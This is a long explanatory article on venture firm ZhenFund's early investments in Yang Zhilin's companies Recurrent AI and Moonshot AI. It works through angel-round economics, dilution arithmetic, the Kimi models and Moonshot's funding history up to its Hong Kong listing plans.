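# ZhenFund's early investment in Moonshot AI and its founder Yang Zhilin

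## ZhenFund's first investment in Yang Zhilin: Recurrent AI

ZhenFund, a Beijing venture capital firm that specialises in very young companies, has backed the computer scientist Yang Zhilin twice. It invested first in Recurrent AI, which makes software for sales teams, and then in Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi assistant. Moonshot's valuation reached $50 billion in 2026, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026).

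ZhenFund's better-known investment in Yang was its second, in Moonshot. ION Analytics' *Deal focus* lists ZhenFund among the investors in Moonshot's first outside funding round, in 2023. By then, ZhenFund already had a stake in Yang's earlier company, Recurrent AI, and their relationship began with that investment.

### ZhenFund and angel investing

Bob Xu and Victor Wang set up ZhenFund in 2011 with Sequoia Capital China, now called HongShan. The two had earlier co-founded New Oriental, a chain of English tutoring schools that listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and had been investing their own money in start-ups since 2007. ZhenFund lists Anna Fang, a Stanford business graduate, as a third co-founder. The firm says the idea came from former New Oriental students who, after the listing, asked Xu to back their ventures.

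An angel investor buys a minority stake in a company in its first outside funding round, the angel round, when it has a team and a plan but little or no product. The investor mostly judges the people, because there are no accounts worth studying. Most of these companies fail, but the business still works because the investor can lose only the money invested, while the possible gain is unlimited. Suppose a fund writes twenty cheques of $1 million each. Fourteen companies go under, five return the money and one returns it forty times over. The fund gets back $45 million on $20 million. Without the one winner, it would get back $5 million on $19 million. Turning down the one good company would therefore hurt the fund much more than backing a fifteenth bad one.

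According to F4 Fund's directory of venture investors, ZhenFund writes cheques of $250,000 to $3 million and spends about two weeks on a deal. That leaves little time to learn a market, and the partners' profiles on ZhenFund's site largely describe judging founders and their temperament. "Character comes before capability," says managing director Fangzhou Yao. The profiles are written to attract founders, so they warrant some skepticism, but one describes an actual case.

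Yusen Dai, now a managing partner at ZhenFund, dropped out of Stanford at 22 to start a company in China. Dai admits that the business model was "far from reliable" and that every venture capitalist the founders met turned them down except Bob Xu, who gave them $200,000. The first project failed within six months. With the RMB 300,000 they had left, the founders launched Jumei, an online retailer, which listed in New York in 2014 at a market value of $4 billion. Its value then fell by 90%. Dai doesn't say when Xu sold, so it is unclear how much Xu made. Dai joined ZhenFund in 2017, and the firm credits him with backing Yang.

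### How a stake is priced, and how it shrinks

When a company raises money, it first agrees with the investors on its pre-money valuation, which is what it is worth without their money. The post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money. The investors' percentage stake is their money divided by the post-money valuation.

Take a company with 8 million shares, all in the founders' hands, and a pre-money valuation of $8 million. Each share is worth $1. An angel investor puts in $2 million and the company issues 2 million new shares in return. The post-money valuation is $10 million and the angel holds 20%. (Dividing by the pre-money figure gives 25%, which is a common slip.)

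A year later the company is doing well and raises another $10 million at a pre-money valuation of $30 million. It has 10 million shares by now, so each costs $3, and it issues about 3.3 million more. The angel still has 2 million shares, but out of 13.3 million, which is 15%. This fall in percentage is called dilution. Even so, 15% of the $40 million post-money valuation is $6 million, three times the original cheque.

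Each funding round generally multiplies an existing holder's percentage by the pre-money valuation divided by the post-money valuation. Five rounds that each sell 15% of the company turn a 20% stake into just under 9%, unless the holder buys more shares along the way. Early investors in a large company that has raised many rounds can therefore own quite small percentages. A valuation applies the price of the newest shares to all the shares, but an investor has no cash until somebody buys the stake.

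Moonshot's $50 billion valuation is not enough to calculate ZhenFund's gain. The calculation also requires the percentage ZhenFund owned when it first invested, the terms of every later round, and a record of any shares it has bought or sold since then.

### Yang Zhilin before the company

Yang was born in Shantou, Guangdong province, in 1992. The fullest English account of his early years is Caixin Global's machine-generated summary of a longer profile, so some details may be wrong. He joined his school's programme for the informatics olympiad, a programming contest, which led him to Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2011. He began in thermodynamics, switched to computer science and graduated first in his class. His supervisor was Tang Jie, who later co-founded Z.ai, a competitor of Moonshot. Yang also drummed in a student rock band whose guitarist, Zhou Xinyu, later co-founded Moonshot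 with him. Another Tsinghua classmate, Zhang Yutao, co-founded both of Yang's companies.

Yang went from Tsinghua to Carnegie Mellon University for a doctorate in computer science. His advisors were Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who was also running AI research at Apple at the time, and William Cohen of Google. Yang finished in 2019, after four years, compared with the usual six according to InternetUA's *Китайський ШІ-тигр. Хто такий Ян Чжилінь* (2026).

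Yang made his name with two 2019 papers on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Transformers at the time read text in fixed-length chunks and carried nothing over from one chunk to the next. One of the papers, Transformer-XL, stores the network's internal results for each chunk and uses them when processing the next, so something early in a long text can still affect how the network processes something much later.

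Language models were usually trained to predict each word from the words before it. XLNet, released in June 2019, varies the order of prediction. In "the bank raised its rates", the model may have to predict "bank" from "raised" and "rates" at one point, and "rates" from "bank" at another. This teaches it to use the context on both sides of a word. Google's BERT, then the leading model, learned to do this by filling in blanked-out words. XLNet outperformed BERT on 20 language tasks, according to InternetUA.

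According to Salakhutdinov, as retold by InternetUA, an executive who reported directly to Tim Cook asked whether Yang would accept an offer from Apple, which was willing to let him work from Beijing. Yang declined because, according to Caixin Global, he believed large technology companies were too slow to turn AI research into products.

### Recurrent AI's business

Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026) dates the founding of Recurrent AI to 2016, early in Yang's doctorate and about three years before he turned down Apple. His co-founders were Zhang Yutao and Chen Qicong, another Carnegie Mellon graduate. Yang was still writing papers and doing internships at Google and Facebook in those first years, so the other two presumably did much of the daily work, though how the three divided it is unclear.

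Recurrent AI's product was for companies that sell by talking to people. *Recurrent AI Leading SalesTech Company*, a portfolio entry by its investor GSR Ventures, describes software that turns recorded customer conversations into text. The software then checks every conversation for quality, whereas a call-centre supervisor would have time for only a sample. It also uses the transcripts to build a profile of each customer and write reports for managers. Recurrent AI promised buyers lower labour costs and a higher share of calls ending in a sale.

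Analyzing sales calls is very different from running a general-purpose chatbot, but it is still a language problem. A remark in the second minute of a call may explain a refusal in the twentieth, and Transformer-XL was good at connecting distant passages like these. It is unclear from its investors' descriptions whether Recurrent AI built either of Yang's research models into its product.

In 2021 Recurrent AI worked with Huawei Cloud, the Chinese telecoms group's computing arm, on the Pangu language model. Caixin Global reports that Pangu's makers billed it as the first Chinese-language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. That was roughly 300 times as many as XLNet's 340 million. Yang also took part in Wu Dao, a large-model project at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

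It is hard to judge how much of Pangu was Recurrent AI's work. Sun (2024), writing for the business outlet TMTPost, also says that Moonshot's core team worked on Pangu and Wu Dao, but that sentence reads like a company biography and may come from Moonshot itself. A statement from Huawei would be stronger evidence. But even a modest part would mean that some people at a sales-software firm had experience with very large language models a year before ChatGPT came out, when few people did.

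### The money, and ZhenFund's part in it

Caixin Global reports that Recurrent AI raised nearly $100 million in total from HongShan, ZhenFund, GSR Ventures, Boyu Capital and others. It does not break down the figure, and the well-documented rounds add up to much less.

*Recurrent.ai announces Series A funding*, from Gunderson Dettmer, the law firm that acted for the company, records a $10 million round led by ZhenFund, with GSR Ventures, Eminence Ventures and WestSummit Capital also investing. The other record is MergerLinks' *Boyu Investment and Sequoia led a $38m round in Recurrent AI* (December 2021).

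The two rounds come to $48 million, about half of Caixin Global's total. There was very probably at least one more round. In a clumsy translation of the 2021 announcement, Zheng Qingsheng, a partner at Sequoia China, says he is happy to "continue to add" to the company. This suggests that Sequoia was already a shareholder, yet it is not among the investors in Gunderson Dettmer's notice. Caixin Global's total may well be right, though it rests on one machine-made sentence.

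The law firm's notice does not give the date or amount of ZhenFund's Series A investment, or the partner in charge. Chinese-language funding reports may include these details.

The date must be before December 2021 if the rounds came in the usual order. GSR's portfolio entry has a 2020 copyright line, so at least GSR had probably invested by about then. This is weak evidence, because companies often forget to update such lines and GSR could have invested before the Series A.

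A lead investor negotiates the terms and usually invests the most. If ZhenFund invested the most, and the four firms supplied the whole $10 million, it put in more than $2.5 million, which would be near the top of the range that F4 Fund gives for the firm. But this is a guess based on what lead investors usually do. The percentage stake ZhenFund bought can't be estimated even roughly, because the valuation is missing too.

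Dai is the obvious candidate for the partner behind the investment. He had been at the firm since 2017, and ZhenFund's site names Yang among the founders he backs. The site lists Moonshot among his companies but not Recurrent AI, which no other partner's profile there mentions either. An investor might well leave a modest sales-software company off a short list of successes, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

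A $10 million Series A is an oddly large and late round for a firm that made its name with first cheques. Companies normally raise a Series A after the angel stage, when they have a working product and some customers. Unless ZhenFund had already put in a smaller sum at the start, which is quite possible, it first backed Yang at a fairly conventional stage and took an earlier, riskier position only with Moonshot.

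By 2022, ZhenFund had a minority stake in a business-software company. The 2021 round had diluted that stake, unless ZhenFund bought more shares. At a hypothetical post-money valuation of $200 million, the $38 million would have bought 19%, and every earlier holder would have kept 81% of its previous percentage. Recurrent AI had well-known investors and, by Zheng's account, many important customers, but nothing about it suggested a company worth tens of billions.

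ZhenFund also knew the founder. An early shareholder normally gets regular reports and can watch how a founder hires, spends and copes with a bad quarter, which an investor can't learn about a stranger in two weeks. For a firm that says it bets on people, this knowledge was arguably worth more than the shares. But HongShan, GSR Ventures and Boyu Capital had it too, so it can't by itself explain who backed Yang the second time. HongShan also invested in Moonshot, while GSR Ventures and Boyu Capital were among the Recurrent AI investors who went to arbitration over his departure in 2023. *GSR Ventures Partner Responds to Arbitration Over Moonshot AI Spin-Off* (Sun, 2024) reported that Moonshot's lawyers called the case baseless.

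## Moonshot AI's founding in 2023 and ZhenFund's angel investment

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while Yang was still at Recurrent AI. According to Caixin Global, Yang saw late 2022 as a turning point because by then the internet held plenty of high-quality text, computing infrastructure was mature, and there was an effective way to train transformers. A start-up could now try to build a general language model, which can answer questions and write about almost anything, instead of software for one job such as checking sales calls.

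In a statement he published in late 2024, during the dispute with Recurrent AI's other investors, Yang said he decided to found Moonshot at the end of 2022. Beijing Business Today quotes him as saying that in February 2023 he and Recurrent AI's chief executive, Chen Qicong, agreed that Moonshot would be a separate company and that Recurrent AI would get some Moonshot shares for free. Yang says written records of the talks exist. The timing matters in the dispute, so he has a reason to date the agreement early.

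Moonshot was founded in April 2023, according to registry data in *月之暗面增资至约1437万* (2026), from the business site Caijing (财经网). Its Chinese name means "the dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album. Zhang Yutao left Recurrent AI with Yang and became chief technology officer. Zhou Xinyu, the guitarist from Yang's student band, took on model training. AI Technology Review's *The Rise of Moonshot from the Perspective of China's LLMs* (2024) also lists Wu Yuxin as a co-founder. Zhou and Wu had worked at companies such as Meta and the Chinese AI firm Megvii.

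Yang also invited Zhang Yutong (not Zhang Yutao), a partner at GSR Ventures, to join as a co-founder. He explained in his 2024 statement that he had little experience of business, strategy or fundraising, and that she was the best person he knew for all three. He did not say when she joined, which later became contentious.

### One angel round, with two dates

Two accounts of Moonshot's first funding seem at first to describe different deals.

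| | AI Technology Review | ION Analytics |
|---|---|---|
| First round | April 2023: Sequoia China, ZhenFund, "Lisi Capital"; valuation $300 million | About June 2023: HongShan, Monolith Management, ZhenFund and others; no valuation |
| Next round | June 2023: led by Ant Group, Alibaba and Meituan; $770 million post-money | October 2023: first part led by Long-Z, a fund supported by Meituan |

The investors in the first round are the same. Sequoia China is HongShan's old name, and Lisi is Monolith's Chinese name. The Phoenix news site (凤凰网) report *月之暗面“金主”再募5亿美元，重仓中国AI* (2026) gives both of Monolith's names together. The same three firms would be unlikely to do two first rounds two months apart, so this was almost certainly one round.

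The dates probably differ because weeks or months can pass between agreeing on a price and receiving the money, while lawyers draft the contracts. Meituan appears in both accounts of the next round, but four months apart. Long-Z's partner Xinyu Wang started work on Moonshot in May 2023, when Yang opened the company to outside investors, and Long-Z suggested people for Moonshot to hire before it invested. A deal discussed in June and completed in October would fit that timeline well.

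If Yang opened to outsiders only in May, the April investors were probably people he already knew. HongShan and ZhenFund held shares in Recurrent AI. Monolith was new, but its founders were Cao Xi, a former Sequoia China partner, and Tim Wang, formerly of Boyu Capital, another Recurrent AI shareholder. These investors most likely agreed on terms around April and finished the paperwork by about June, though a company filing could still disprove this.

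Neither account names a lead investor. In AI Technology Review, an investor who turned Moonshot down recalls being invited to a further round "after Sequoia's initial investment". This faintly suggests that HongShan led the first round, but he may have described the round as Sequoia's only because HongShan was the most famous investor involved.

### What ZhenFund may have paid

None of these accounts gives the size of ZhenFund's cheque or its percentage stake, and neither figure appears to be public.

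The Chinese company registry is not much help in tracing ZhenFund's stake. Caijing's notice names Yang, Zhou and a Shenzhen investment fund as shareholders "and others". ZhenFund could be among the others, or it could have held its shares elsewhere. Moonshot used an offshore structure common among Chinese technology companies, according to Caixin's Chinese-language profile of Yang. In this structure, investors own shares in a foreign holding company, which controls the Chinese business through contracts. The registry covers only the Chinese business, so Yang's 51.83% of the Chinese entity, a figure Caixin takes from the registry, may be quite different from his share of the whole group.

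Sacra's *Moonshot AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report of 13 November 2026 that Moonshot was shutting down its Cayman Islands holding company and moving investors' stakes to the Chinese entity. Once the stakes have moved, the registry or a listing prospectus could show what ZhenFund owns, though not necessarily what it paid in 2023.

Only a rough estimate of the angel round is possible for now. *Moonshot AI Secures Over USD 1 Billion* (Liao, 2024) puts Moonshot's total funding in 2023 at over $200 million. AI Technology Review's valuations of $600 million pre-money and $770 million post-money imply that the second round raised $170 million. That leaves about $30 million for the angel round, or 10% of the company at a $300 million valuation. If three investors split the round evenly, each would have put in $10 million for 3.3%.

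But $10 million is more than three times the largest cheque that F4 Fund's directory lists for ZhenFund. A $3 million cheque would have bought 1%. So ZhenFund either made an unusually large investment by its standards or got a small stake. This estimate could be wrong for several reasons. The figure of "over $200 million" is only a minimum, there may have been more than three investors, and Liao's article gives Moonshot's 2024 valuation as $25 billion, which is ten times too high. A reasonable guess is that ZhenFund's initial stake was between 1% and 3%.

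The $300 million valuation is more informative than the missing figure for ZhenFund's stake. Bob Xu's $200,000 for Dai's first company was a classic angel investment, in which almost any success would have brought a large return. Moonshot was expensive from the start. It had no model of its own, and it still had only 20 employees when Long-Z was considering it. For an investor to make forty times its money from a $300 million valuation, the company has to reach $12 billion, or more after dilution. ZhenFund was taking an early-stage risk without getting an early-stage price, which makes sense only if it thought Moonshot could become one of the largest start-ups in China.

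### What the partners said, and when

ZhenFund's belief in founders predates Moonshot's success. A January 2020 entry on its *ZhenNews* page calls the "soft quality of entrepreneurs" the key to a company's long-term development.

In 2022 Yuan Liu, a ZhenFund partner, told a Beijing News reporter during the HICOOL entrepreneurs' summit that "technology should be a means rather than an end itself." ZhenFund later republished the interview. One of Moonshot's backers took nearly the opposite line in 2024, telling AI Technology Review that they were not asking for commercialisation yet and wanted the company to perfect its technology first. Liu was talking about start-ups in general, so the two remarks do not strictly contradict each other, but his interview would not have led a reader in 2022 to expect the investment.

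Two one-line teasers on ZhenFund's news page are the closest thing to a statement from the time of the deal. On 10 February 2023 the firm posted that "the key word is 'young genius + veterans'". Four days later it put out an open call for founders who could lead a new generation of start-ups. Yang, then 30, says he reached his agreement with Chen that month. However, the teasers name no one and the page's entries for 2023 don't mention Moonshot, so they don't establish that Yang was the "young genius".

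The only remark about Yang himself is Dai's, and it is second-hand. Ermao's April 2026 column, *Kimi's problem is not with its competitors, but with its starting point*, reports that Dai wrote in an article that people at Tsinghua had regarded Yang as a "god among gods". Ermao doesn't say when or for what occasion Dai wrote the article. By the time of the column, Moonshot's valuation had passed $18 billion, which made it easy to praise Yang.

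Still, there is good evidence that Yang had this reputation long before. In 2014 his supervisor Tang Jie recommended him for Tsinghua's top scholarship and called him the best and most talented student he had seen in years, according to Caixin's profile. Moonshot didn't exist then, so Tang had no stake in it to promote. Dai's remark doesn't show how much this reputation mattered to the investment, or whether he had any doubts in 2023. The profiles of Bob Xu, Anna Fang and Yuan Liu on ZhenFund's site don't mention Yang, but this means little because they mostly describe each partner's own deals.

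### Wang Huiwen, the other founder Dai backed

ZhenFund's site lists two founders whom Dai has backed in AI, Yang and Wang Huiwen. Wang co-founded the delivery company Meituan and started an AI company, Lightyear, in early 2023. ZhenFund does not specify which of Wang's companies it funded, but it was most likely Lightyear.

In the spring of 2023, Wang would have looked like the safer choice to most investors because he had helped build one of China's biggest internet companies. Yang had a stronger research record, but his business experience was at a modest-sized sales-software firm. Wang fell ill and stepped down in June 2023, and Meituan bought Lightyear. It is unclear whether ZhenFund made or lost money on the sale, but Lightyear did not become a success on Moonshot's scale.

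Wang's illness shows a weakness of betting on a person, because the investment can depend on one individual's health in a way that a bet on an established product usually doesn't. It doesn't show that Dai misjudged Wang. But it does make the Moonshot investment harder to present as good judgement, since Dai backed two admired founders in the same field at about the same time, and the one with less business experience turned out to be the more important bet.

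By 2024, investors were telling AI Technology Review that success in the internet era might be no advantage in AI, and could even be a burden. That may be true, but they said it in hindsight, when Lightyear had already been gone for most of a year. In February 2023, ZhenFund itself was still advertising for veterans.

### Manus and the case for following a founder

Yuan Liu has described another ZhenFund investment, Manus, as a bet on a person. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, and it attracted worldwide attention in early 2025. Founder Park, a Chinese outlet for start-up founders, interviewed Liu on 6 May 2025, and NetEase reposted the interview as 网易's *中国 AI 投资人* (2026). Liu said that anyone searching for agent companies could never have invested in Manus. ZhenFund had backed its founder, Xiao Hong, four times, beginning with his previous project.

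"Never" is too strong. Manus raised money from a Silicon Valley investor once it had a product, so an investor looking for agents could have found it, though later and presumably at a higher price. Liu's point holds for the early cheques, because Manus had not yet built an agent.

Other investors in the same interview support him. Ren Bobing of Sinovation Ventures recalled that Xiao's company spent part of 2024 without a second source of growth. Zheng Can of Linear Capital said the team kept changing direction until it arrived at Manus. An investor who had bought into a particular product would have had little reason to stay. But Ren also credited two people who joined Xiao later, Zhang Tao and Ji Yichao, known as Peak. ZhenFund could not have been betting on them when it first invested in Xiao, except by betting on his ability to recruit.

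Moonshot is a weaker example of choosing the person over the product. Yang had already written two well-known papers on language models, so an investor who cared only about the technology would also have found him. One of Moonshot's backers told AI Technology Review that he looked for the strongest person in the relevant technology because AI was a technology-driven business. His approach and ZhenFund's both lead to Yang, so Moonshot's success doesn't show which is better.

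### Does Moonshot support a policy of backing known founders?

If knowing founders helps, ZhenFund's investments in people it has backed before should do better than its investments in equally qualified strangers. The firm should also avoid some bad companies because it knows their founders well enough to turn them down. One success is very little evidence for either claim, especially if people ask about it only because it succeeded.

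Moonshot's success is only weak evidence that familiarity with a founder helps, as a made-up example illustrates. Suppose ZhenFund has backed 30 founders a second time, and one in 20 such investments produces a giant company if familiarity helps, but one in 40 if it doesn't. The chance of at least one giant among the 30 is 1 − 0.95³⁰, about 79%, if familiarity helps, and 1 − 0.975³⁰, about 53%, if it doesn't. Someone who began with even odds that familiarity helps should move only to about 60% after learning that there was at least one giant. If Moonshot is the only one, they should hardly move at all, since the chance of exactly one giant is 34% with the higher success rate and 36% with the lower.

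The events around the angel round also fit the theory poorly. GSR Ventures and Boyu Capital knew Yang from Recurrent AI too, but neither is among the named angel investors. A person close to Moonshot told Beijing Business Today that the investors now in dispute with the company had not thought much of it at first. This account comes from one side of a bitter dispute, but if it is right, firms that knew Yang reached opposite conclusions about Moonshot.

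Long-Z, which is not among Recurrent AI's known investors, reached much the same view of Yang within months. Xinyu Wang told ION Analytics that he was impressed by Yang's grasp of AI, academic background and "genuine personality".

Knowing Yang may instead have helped ZhenFund invest at a lower price. According to AI Technology Review, Moonshot's valuation rose from $300 million after the angel round to $600 million before the next one. An investor who already knew Yang could commit sooner than those who had yet to meet him, and pay half as much per share. That is a real advantage, though a smaller one than finding an exceptional founder whom all other investors had overlooked.

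Some investors knew how good Yang was and still had sensible reasons to decline. The one who turned Moonshot down worried about computing resources and data, and thought Yang could attract brilliant young people but might struggle to recruit senior engineers. Yang's decision to bring in Zhang Yutong suggests that he also saw gaps in his team, though different ones.

Founder Park's 2025 interview includes a broader doubt that building models is "not a VC game" because DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, had already shown everyone how to do it. The remark is unattributed in a list of highlights from more than ten investment firms, so it should not be credited to Liu. A ZhenFund partner could reasonably have agreed with it, even with Moonshot in the portfolio, because training models takes far more money than a firm writing $3 million cheques can supply. After the angel round, Moonshot's survival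 depended on much richer investors.

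## Kimi, Moonshot's later funding and the value of an early stake

Moonshot launched its first product, a chatbot called Kimi Chat, in October 2023, the same month Long-Z led part of its second funding round. Kimi ran on Moonshot-v1, a model with about 100 billion parameters. According to ION Analytics, that was comparable to models from ByteDance and several Chinese start-ups, while OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly had 1.76 trillion. With 20 employees, Moonshot was not going to beat OpenAI on model size, but Long-Z's Xinyu Wang thought it could still "shine in specific areas". Moonshot chose to focus on long documents.

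### Long documents and the first billion

A chatbot can only work with text that fits in its context window, the amount it can take in at once. If a contract is too long, the user has to split it up, or the software has to select the passages likely to matter and give the model only those. Either way, the model may miss an exception on page 90 that cancels a promise on page 3. Kimi accepted 200,000 Chinese characters at launch, about the length of a novel, so most people could paste in a whole document and ask about it. By early 2024 the limit was 2 million characters.

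This is hard because a standard transformer compares every piece of a text with every earlier piece. Ten times as much text means roughly a hundred times as many comparisons. Engineers have shortcuts, but many lose detail. Moonshot claimed that Kimi's long context was "lossless". Yang had worked on the problem since Transformer-XL. In November 2023, he told an industry event that processing long texts was critical to the future of AI models, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese start-up Moonshot AI raises US$1 billion in funding round*.

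A surge of traffic crashed Kimi around the time of the 2-million upgrade, which suggests that long input attracted users. The later growth is harder to attribute to that feature alone, because Moonshot was also paying for advertising. Moonshot claimed 36 million monthly active users by November 2024, according to Caixin Global, but it is unclear whether that figure includes people who used Kimi on the web or inside WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, as well as those with the phone app.

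In February 2024, while Kimi was growing rapidly in popularity, Moonshot raised about $1 billion at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. Alibaba and HongShan led the round, and Moonshot had about 80 employees at the time. How much the round diluted the angel investors depends heavily on whether the valuation was pre-money or post-money. The new investors bought about 40% of the company if it was post-money, but only about 29% if it was pre-money.

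In May 2024, Tencent was considering an investment in Moonshot at a pre-money valuation of $3 billion and wanted closer ties between Moonshot and WeChat, according to *Humans Finds AI Not Trustworthy* (Sun, 2024). This suggests that February's $2.5 billion valuation was post-money. If it had been pre-money, Moonshot would have been worth $3.5 billion after that round and then accepted a lower valuation three months later, while Kimi was growing. Caixin Global includes Tencent among the investors who put over $1.3 billion into Moonshot that year. Subtracting the February round leaves about $300 million for the later one. There is no good evidence that Tencent led it.

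Moonshot had barely begun to charge users by then. That May it was testing "tips" that bought priority access at busy times, priced from 5.2 yuan for four days to 399 yuan for a year. Its ability to sell priority access suggests that computing power was already short.

### DeepSeek and the open-weight models

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for the quality of its model. Moonshot had been paying to attract users, but investors now cared less about how many users a company had and more about whether it could build a leading model. Moonshot cut its advertising, abandoned a model called K1 and put its resources into a more ambitious one, K2.

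K2 came out in July 2025 with 1 trillion parameters. It was then the largest open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Giving a model away gets developers to try it. The search company Perplexity and the cloud platform Vercel were among those that built K2 models into their products, according to Caixin Global's *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026).

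The size of these models also protects some of the revenue. K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory just to load, so most customers have to pay a provider to run it. That provider can be a competitor of Moonshot's, though, and Moonshot has been negotiating deals under which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would host K3 and share the revenue, according to China Money Network.

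Moonshot said K3 outperformed every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Technology shares fell after the launch, which suggests investors took the claim seriously. An improved version, K3.1 Pro, followed on 23 October, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on the Progress Index, compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

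### From $4 billion to $50 billion

Moonshot's valuation rose only modestly while the company changed strategy, from about $3.3 billion after Tencent's round in 2024 to about $4 billion in December 2025, when it raised $500 million. In a letter to staff on 31 December, Yang said Moonshot had more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash and was in no hurry to go public.

The valuation then rose about twelvefold in seven months. Dina (2026), in *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*, counts the fundraising that began in June as the third round since December. *Moonshot AI eyes US$30 billion valuation as China's AI race intensifies* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the previous round, completed in May, valued Moonshot at $20 billion. That figure came from HF Capital, which advised on the deal and later deleted the details from its WeChat post.

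In July Moonshot raised $3.5 billion, more than the $1 billion to $2 billion it had originally wanted, according to a Bloomberg story that ChinaTechNews reprinted as *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). The valuation was US$35 billion; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Moonshot immediately approached investors about a final private round at a $50 billion valuation. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) calls this the G round. It was reportedly complete by early October, according to the Hong Kong Commercial Daily (香港商報) in *月之暗面據報完成最後一輪融資* (2026).

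| Date | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | About $170 million | Long-Z (first part) | $770 million post-money | ION Analytics; AI Technology Review |
| February 2024 | About $1 billion | Alibaba, HongShan | About $2.5 billion, probably post-money | South China Morning Post |
| Mid-2024 | About $300 million | Unclear; Tencent took part | $3 billion pre-money | Sun; Caixin Global |
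| December 2025 | $500 million | Unclear | About $4 billion, probably post-money | Caixin Global; Dina |
| Early 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | About $8 billion, rising past $18 billion by April; basis unclear | Caixin Global; Ermao |
| May 2026 | Reportedly $2 billion | Unclear | $20 billion, probably post-money | Jiang (valuation only) |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | Unclear | $35 billion post-money | ChinaTechNews; Phoenix |
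| August to October 2026 | Undisclosed | Unclear | $50 billion pre-money | TechNode; Hong Kong Commercial Daily |

Some of these amounts are uncertain. The $170 million for 2023 is the difference between AI Technology Review's two valuations, whereas ION Analytics mentions a round of approximately $300 million. The amounts in the table add up to about $7.5 billion, but China Money Network gives a total of "over $5.5 billion". The two totals are technically compatible, but the $2 billion difference is large, and one of the rounds may have been smaller than reported.

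Moonshot's valuation had already risen from $4 billion to $20 billion by May, two months before K3 came out, so K3 does not account for the whole rise. Sales were growing, and two competitors, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax, had listed in Hong Kong early in the year to strong demand. Those listings probably made investors willing to pay more for the next Chinese AI company. A good part of the angel investors' paper gain therefore probably comes from investor sentiment, which can change.

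Moonshot's revenue is much smaller than its valuation. The usual measure for a company like Moonshot is annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is recurring revenue at one moment scaled up to a year. A company with $25 million of subscriptions in a month has an ARR of $300 million, even if that is its first month. *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), another Bloomberg story carried by ChinaTechNews, cites unnamed people who put Moonshot's ARR at $200 million in April 2026 and $300 million in June. At a $35 billion valuation, investors were paying almost 120 times the June figure.

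One person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that daily sales rose at least sixfold after K3's launch. Six times June's ARR would be $1.8 billion, so an ARR of over $1 billion by August is plausible. But launch weeks are unusual, and only published accounts will show how much of the increase lasted.

### A worked example of an early stake

Suppose an investor owned 5% of Moonshot after the angel round and never bought or sold a share. Each later round multiplied that percentage by

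1 − (amount raised ÷ post-money valuation).

In October 2023 this was 1 − 170/770, or 0.78. In February 2024 it was 1 − 1,000/2,500, or 0.60, by far the largest dilution. Tencent's round gives 0.91 and the December 2025 round 0.875. The May and July 2026 rounds each sold about 10%, which gives 0.90 twice. The early-2026 money needs an assumption, and 10% is a reasonable guess, so that is another 0.90. Together:

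5% × 0.78 × 0.60 × 0.91 × 0.875 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 1.36%

The amount raised in the last private round doesn't affect the value of the stake, because new money reduces the investor's percentage by the same factor that it raises the company's valuation. The stake is therefore worth 1.36% of the $50 billion pre-money valuation, or about $680 million. At the angel round's $300 million valuation, 5% cost $15 million, so the investor has made about 45 times the original money on paper, compared with 167 times without dilution.

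ZhenFund's stake was probably smaller than 5%. If the fund began with 1% to 3%, as guessed in the previous section, the same calculation gives a value of $140 million to $410 million. The multiple is 45 in every case, because it depends only on how much the share price has risen.

Changing either of two weak numbers would not alter the rough size of the estimate. If the early-2026 rounds sold 20% of the company instead of 10%, the hypothetical 5% stake would be worth about $600 million. If the $2.5 billion valuation in February 2024 was pre-money rather than post-money, the stake would be worth about $810 million.

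The calculation leaves out factors that could matter more. Early investors often have a right to buy shares in later rounds to keep their percentage from falling, and ZhenFund may have used one. That would make its stake larger, but the later shares would have cost far more and returned far less. ZhenFund may also have sold some shares, as early funds often do when a company stays private for years, leaving it with cash and a smaller stake. Companies also set aside shares for staff. If Moonshot created new staff shares equal to 10% of the company after the angel round, the $680 million figure would fall to about $610 million.

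### The move to China and the listing

After Chinese regulators introduced new rules, Moonshot had to unwind its offshore structure before it could go public, Osawa reports in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*.

Part of this appears in the Chinese company registry. In early July 2026, a fund connected with China's social security system and a Shenzhen investment fund became shareholders of the Chinese business, according to a notice on Phoenix. On 29 July the business became a joint-stock company, the form it needs for a listing, and added Zhang Yutong to its board. In late September its registered capital rose from 2.24 million yuan to 11.58 million, according to *月之暗面注册资本增至1157.53万元* in the Securities Times (证券时报). By 10 October it was 14.37 million, according to Caijing.

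Registered capital is an accounting figure that has little to do with a company's valuation. It could have risen fivefold because the offshore investors were receiving shares in the Chinese company, or because Moonshot had turned reserves into new shares for all its existing owners, which would leave each owner's percentage unchanged. The Securities Times lists the same three shareholders as Caijing and no ZhenFund vehicle, so it is unclear from the September increase whether ZhenFund now holds its shares in China.

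Moonshot's listing plan has changed several times. Yang was in no hurry to list in December 2025, but by July 2026 the company had sent investors a shareholder resolution on a Hong Kong listing that could come within six months. On 5 August TechNode cited a source who denied that Moonshot would file that month. In early September the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Moonshot had filed confidentially. A confidential filing keeps the draft prospectus, including its list of shareholders, private for the time being.

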